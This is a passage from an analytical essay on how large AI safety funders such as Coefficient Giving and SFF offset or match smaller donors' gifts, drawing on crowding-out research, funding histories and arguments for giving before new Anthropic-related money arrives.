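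A full offset is sometimes reasonable. Open Philanthropy also reduced a grant to a researcher who had found other money, and the researcher thought this was fair because the grant paid a salary for a fixed period. A full offset can also make sense for a project that could do harm by growing too quickly. In most cases, though, it gives applicants a reason to hide their other funding and smaller funders a reason to avoid projects a larger one might support.

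### Rules for sharing the cost

One evaluator for SFF has described a rule much like GiveWell's compromise. If one funder thinks a group should get $400,000 and an equally wealthy funder thinks it should get $200,000, each pays half of its own figure, so the group receives $300,000.

A simpler rule is for the large funder to pay a fixed share. In 2015 GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures pay 50 percent of what GiveWell's top charities could use. Hoffman argued in *GiveWell*, a critical series of blog posts, that Good Ventures' fair share was substantially higher. The rule lasted about a year. According to a note added to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), the foundation has since 2016 based its budget for these charities on its overall priorities, not the size of their funding gaps. It still had a reason to leave gaps open. Coefficient Giving (2016) did not want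 a reputation for filling every good funding gap, because other donors would then learn to avoid the causes it liked.

Open Philanthropy applied a similar share to AI safety. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget with a $3.75 million grant over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). A supporter who gave to MIRI during that time could therefore reduce Open Philanthropy's contribution only when the grant came up for renewal.

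Some groups set their own limit on how much one funder can give. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group won't let one funder supply more than a share f of its budget, each $1 from other sources makes room for f / (1 − f) dollars from that funder. At a limit of one half, this is $1, and at one third it is $0.50. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match and has sometimes made it a formal $1-for-$1 match.

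| How the large funder sets its grant | Offset rate | The group gains from a $100 gift |
|---|---|---|
| Tops the group up to a fixed budget | 100% | $0 |
| Meets the other donor halfway, as with SCI | 50% | $50 |
| Decides in advance and does not adjust | 0% | $100 |
| Gives as much as all other donors together | −100% | $200 |

The last row is effectively a match, so it raises the same question as SFF's pledges about where the large funder's extra $100 would otherwise have gone. If Coefficient Giving would have granted it to another AI safety group, the field gains only the donor's $100. That may be too pessimistic for the current year. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing holding back its growth. A larger grant to a group it already knows takes little staff time, so it may not displace another grant until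 much later. Limited staff time also means that money the funder saves through an offset may sit unspent for a while.

### Evidence from government grants

No study has measured how much large AI safety funders reduce their giving when other donors give more. The closest large body of research is on whether private donations fall when a government funds a charity, an effect economists call crowding out. If donors cared only about the total a charity receives, each $1 from the government would reduce donations by $1.

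*Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a meta-analysis by De Wit and Bekkers, found that about two thirds of earlier estimates were negative, meaning government support crowded out donations, and one third were positive. In experiments, an extra $1 of government support reduced donations by $0.64 on average, while in data from real charities and donors it increased them by $0.06. A second meta-analysis, *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, combined 637 estimates from 60 studies and found almost no correlation between government grants and donations.

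Experiments probably exaggerate crowding out, as they do displacement, because participants can see exactly how much the "government" has taken from them for the charity. Real donors seldom know a charity's grant income. But data from real charities can understate crowding out. After a natural disaster, for example, governments and donors both give more to the Red Cross, which can hide any crowding out. Studies that try to correct for this disagree. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) reviews Andreoni's work with Abigail Payne on more than 8,000 American charities, whose donations fell by about 75 cents for each $1 of grants. In Britain, charities that narrowly won National Lottery grants did not lose other income, and small ones gained some.

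Andreoni and Payne also found that about 70 percent of the drop in donations in the American study came from charities cutting back on fundraising after they got a grant. Donors themselves may even have given more because they took the grant as a sign of quality. MIRI's six years without a fundraiser may fit this pattern, since an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave it $15.6 million in 2021. Conditional grants such as SFF's pledges avoid this loss because a group that stops asking for donations also loses the grant.

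Almost all of this research measures how small donors respond to a large funder, but offset depends on how the large funder responds to them. Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, tested both directions using American nonprofits' tax returns. He found strong evidence that government grants attract donations. His estimates also suggested that donations reduce government grants, but chance could explain that result.

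A foundation probably offsets other donations more than a government does. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers know their grantees' budgets and can adjust a single grant in an afternoon, while a government agency usually works from a formula or a fixed program. The offset should also depend on who gives. A few hundred dollars from a supporter is too small to change a multimillion-dollar grant, though many such gifts may affect the next renewal. A $200,000 grant from another foundation is large enough to notice, as the anonymous group discovered. It is therefore plausible that funders offset almost none of most individual gifts in the first year, but 50 percent or more of large grants to a group with little room to grow.

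Donors may keep giving even when someone else offsets their gifts. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes an experiment in which participants could share $10 with a charity of their choice. The experimenters reduced their own payment to the charity by whatever the participant gave, so the charity always received the same amount. Participants still gave about 20 percent of their money. Warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving, can evidently sustain a campaign even when gifts are fully offset, so a campaign's success doesn't rule out a high offset.

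### From small donors to one dominant funder

In its early years, AI safety had no funder large enough to offset other donors' gifts. MIRI relied mainly on gifts from individuals. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, and the whole field spent an estimated $9 million in 2017.

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was for $500,000 over a year. MIRI (2016) called it the largest grant it had ever received and announced it alongside $300,000 from an individual, Blake Borgeson. MIRI hoped to double its research team again, but could do so only if its other donors kept giving as they had the year before. A year later Open Philanthropy made the larger three-year grant. By 2023 it was spending about $46 million a year on AI safety, more than any other funder. It also supplied about 40 percent of the income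 of the Long-Term Future Fund, so the field's funders were less independent than they appeared.

For a few months in 2022, AI safety seemed to have a second very large funder. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, opened in February and granted about $32 million to the field by August. His exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Groups that had counted on promised grants did not get them, and the bankruptcy process required many of those paid after August 11 to return the money. A count of new money in the summer of 2022 would have included millions of dollars that the field did not keep.

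Other funders filled part of the gap. The researcher who accepted a reduced grant from Open Philanthropy had applied after a Future Fund grant fell through. SFF's grant rounds more than doubled from 2022 to 2023. If Jaan Tallinn was responding to the collapse, that increase offset part of the loss, just as funders can offset part of a gain by giving less, though he may have had other reasons.

Since then, new institutions have spread decisions among more people, although much of the money still comes from the same few fortunes. Manifund, founded in 2023, gives individual "regrantors" budgets to spend at their own discretion. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps, and Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. Lightcone Commons, announced in 2026, gets money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund and uses the same software-based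 process as SFF. A shared process can ease the waiting problem, because funders commit their money before they know exactly where the others' will go. SFF settled its own grants before publishing its simulations of a larger budget, so donors who use the simulations to choose a group don't risk reducing that group's SFF grant.

### How small the matches are

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. That year's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

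Totals for the field are less certain. The main funders in Manifund's table gave about $566 million in 2025. Rough estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, including $350 million through Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, though some of the estimates overlap. Coefficient Giving estimated in a 2025 article that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. This implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, about as much as Manifund counted a year later, so the two probably define the field differently.

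Matched money is a small part of the total on any of these definitions.

| | $ million | Share of the $566 million for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SFF money conditional on outside donations, 2025 | 9.7 | 1.7% |
| SFF's 29 pledges plus the donations needed to claim them | 24.3 | 4.3% |
| MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, including the match | 3.4 | 0.6% |
| The field's estimated gain from MIRI's match | 0.18 | 0.03% |
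| Coefficient Giving, August 2026 only | 352 | 62% |

Coefficient Giving committed an average of $11 million a day that August, more than all the money SFF made conditional on outside donations in 2025. If Coefficient Giving changed its 2026 spending on AI safety by 1 percent because of what other donors did, that would be a change of at least $10 million.

### When outside donations attract more money

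A large funder could also give more to a group if it sees the group's donations as evidence that informed people value its work. Heutel's model allows either source of funding to act as a signal to the other, but his evidence, like Andreoni's, is mainly about large grants attracting small donors.

There is little evidence on whether small donors attract large grants in AI safety. Open Philanthropy said it increased MIRI's funding in 2017 mainly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's technical work very positively. It was also less worried than before that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. It did not list MIRI's success with other donors among its reasons. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million soon after the December 2025 campaign, but it is unclear whether he was responding to it.

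Small funders with their own expertise may have more influence. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to recognize that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable, and said it was catching up at the time. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding this research. If a small fund's early grants help a research group survive until a large funder changes its mind, they may bring in far more money than they provide, though nobody has counted how often this happens.

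Outside donations can also pay for things a large funder can't. Coefficient Giving argues that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in delivering medicines, because who pays affects how an audience receives the message. For example, a conservative policy group benefits from conservative funders, and a group working on European law benefits from European ones. Good Ventures also declines some grants that Coefficient Giving would like to make. Donations to groups outside Good Ventures' scope don't reduce what it gives them, so the offset rate is zero.

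Independence matters most to groups that disagree with the largest funder. Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. Transformer reported that she has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Whether or not she is right, the group can make its case only if someone else funds it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* gives another reason for independence, which is that a group with several funders can keep its plans when one of them changes course.

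Coefficient Giving has estimated the size of these advantages, saying it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending. On that estimate, $100 to a well-chosen group outside Good Ventures' scope does as much good as $200 to $500 of the foundation's own marginal grants. Counting only net new money would value the same gift at $100. The estimate deserves some caution because Coefficient Giving was judging its own recommendations and using the estimate to recruit donors. It also dates from October 2025, and the value of an extra grant may have changed as spending roughly tripled.

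### Giving before the Anthropic money arrives

A gift can matter more if it arrives before other donors' money. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, considered whether to dip into his savings because many Anthropic employees share his outlook and might soon be rich. In his example, other donors will give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits it equally, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The $100,000 he could give in either year would add 9 percent to this year's budget but only 1 percent to next year's.

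How much more the $100,000 achieves this year depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful to the charity. If every 1 percent increase in the charity's budget did the same amount of good, it would do nearly nine times as much this year. Kaufman also drew on his own regret at not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

Coefficient Giving similarly argues that its own grants are worth more to groups now than in two years, because groups need time to hire and plan. It also wants the field to be ready for new donors. By this reasoning, a match that only persuades people to give a year early does some good, even though it doesn't increase their total giving over several years.

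Kaufman warned that Anthropic might fail, its stock market listing might take years, or its employees might prefer other causes. The first two risks have faded, but the third remains. When he wrote, people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion, and Anthropic listed in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion. The company's separate Public Benefit Fund may not help AI safety groups much either. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic will keep much of its AI safety research in-house and has suggested AI's effect on jobs as one use for the fund.

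Some nonprofits are already preparing for the new money. GiveDirectly has raised investment to supply many more phones to people who need them to receive its payments, according to an Associated Press story. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the animal welfare research group Wild Animal Initiative, said in the same story that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, does not expect his organization to be "overwhelmingly dominant" as the money arrives.

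The case for giving early is weaker for groups that Coefficient Giving has already helped to expand. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI systems that might be working against their users. An extra $100,000 would add about 0.3 percent to one year of that support. Kaufman's argument applies better to small groups that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund but Anthropic's staff might. For them, $100,000 could pay for a first employee before the larger gifts arrive.
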